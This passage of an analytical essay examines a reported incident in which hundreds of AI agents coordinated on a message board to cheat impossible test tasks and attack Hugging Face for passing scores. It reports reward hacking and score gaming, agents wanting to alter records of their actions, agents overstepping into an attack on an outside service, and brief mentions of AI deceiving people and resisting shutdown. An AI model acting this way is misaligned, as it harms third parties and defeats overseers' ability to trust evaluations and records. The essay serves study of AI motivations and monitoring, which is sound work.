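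This explains where the wish to pass came from, but it doesn't show that the wish was absent. People's goals also form through rewards, if Pope is right. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but the actions were consistent with trying to get a passing score. During training, solving a task and passing it would usually have gone together, like the coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun, but an agent can pass an impossible task only without solving it.

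The tendency to cheat also depends on the task and the instructions. *CheatBench* (2026) compares nine AI agents and reports that an agent that rarely cheats in one kind of task may cheat often in another. Telling agents not to cheat can reduce cheating a good deal but does not stop it. In one chess task, agents cheated much less after a change to a single sentence of the instructions, which now told them to show their ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs. These agents do not seem to want a high score equally in every setting.

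Training could also explain the cooperation. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Some of that training took place while an earlier, unintended message board existed. That board began in May, when an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it. If agents that asked for help tended to score better, training would have reinforced asking, and perhaps answering.

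An agent with such training might also treat a request on the board as an instruction. Wijk and colleagues consider this possible but did not investigate it. One volunteer wrote that it should obey the collective. But obedience cannot explain everything, because agents also refused requests, delayed them and vetoed one another's plans. Also, only a quarter of the agents in the table had joined on another agent's orders.

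Alternatively, the agents may have learned how to behave in a group from human writing, which is full of teams, volunteers and appeals to fairness. Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models* describes their behaviour as "eerily human". Human text very probably supplied the vocabulary, but it is less likely to be the whole explanation, because models that have read similar text differ greatly in how often they reason about other agents. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) recreated parts of the incident with other models. Even with clear evidence that other agents were present, GLM 5.2 considered them in its reasoning just 2% of the time. Its successor, GLM 5.3, did so 92% of the time and often shared what it had found. Both presumably learned from a great deal of human writing, so the difference probably comes from their later training.

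*Liquid intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a stranger explanation, that a model may absorb another model's text into its own work almost as if it had written the text itself. The group would then be a single fragmented agent, and helping a peer would be no more altruistic than using one's left hand to help the right. The post calls this an unproven hypothesis. It would explain why agents joined in so readily, and it fits the fact that nearly all of them ran on the same model. But the agents often distinguished their own interests from the group's, and some began signing messages because one agent could impersonate another, which a single mind would not need to do. Groups can have attitudes of their own, as companies may, but these agents seem to have kept separate ones too.

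### What a chain of thought can reveal

Much of this evidence is what the agents wrote to themselves, and a chain of thought does not directly record what causes a model's actions. Models have learned from people how to give reasons, and they may write down a reason that had no influence on what they did. A person might say "Peers doing it" to excuse something they had already decided to do. In *CheatBench*, agents that wrote that a task might be a test of their honesty cheated no less than the others, so even a relevant thought may not affect behaviour as expected.

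There are reasons to trust these chains of thought more than usual. The agents wrote openly about cheating. They badly wanted to change the record of their actions but showed hardly any interest in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. Wijk and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models have little opportunity to learn to make their reasoning look good. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may instead have been mistaken about what scorers usually read.

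The agents' writing also matches what they did. The agent that asked for consent to send an email did not send it after the veto, and agents that described themselves as poisoned behaved differently from the rest. The researchers could trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it, so they could compare what an agent told others with what it wrote privately.

It is reasonable to be fairly confident that the agents wanted to pass, because their conduct alone supports that inference. They held correct flags, did not submit them and worked for days on getting a transcript accepted. Their concern for peers calls for more caution, because the evidence for it depends much more on what they wrote in their chains of thought. An agent that risked its task might have been kind, obedient or convinced that it had already failed, and its behavior would have looked the same in each case.

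### Whether these goals were alien

Before the incident, and shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote an essay on how human-like the motivations of AI systems were. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives. He agreed that AI systems had already deceived people and resisted being switched off. But he thought they had mostly done so to pursue goals that humans can recognise, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or finishing a task, or perhaps because they had come to value power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI system going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal, "though of course, this could change fast".

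The attack on Hugging Face was far larger than the cases he had in mind, but it does not overturn his judgement. The agents tried to pass a test, find out how it was marked and help others in the same position, as human students have long done. Their goals were also fairly short-term. Some projects continued after the agents that started them had stopped, but everything the agents did in the attack was about a set of test scores.

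The agents pursued these goals in less familiar ways. Most were copies of one model, they formed a working group of hundreds within days, and some gave up their own chance of passing after a few lines of arithmetic. *Liquid intelligence* argues that anyone who imagines a human-like motivational structure behind this is confused, and calls the agents "very alien minds". Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, likewise criticised talk of AI "civilisations" in an article summarised by the university. These objections are mainly to treating the mechanism as human, so they are compatible with Carlsmith's view, which is about what the systems were trying to achieve.

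Carlsmith would not be surprised if the mechanism proved strange. He thinks we might well find current systems' motivations quite alien if we really understood how they make decisions, and that some published chains of thought already give that impression. He also argues that people should learn from good behaviour as well as bad. In this case, that would mean counting the agents that refused and asking why thousands of others with impossible tasks apparently never joined the attack.

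Six days of reading the transcripts for familiar motives would probably not have uncovered an unusual goal. The AI readers sorted the agents' reasons into categories people already understand, such as helping peers or getting a solution. Some passages in the chains of thought were also so compressed that the researchers had to guess what they meant. Nothing suggests that an unusual goal was hidden in them.
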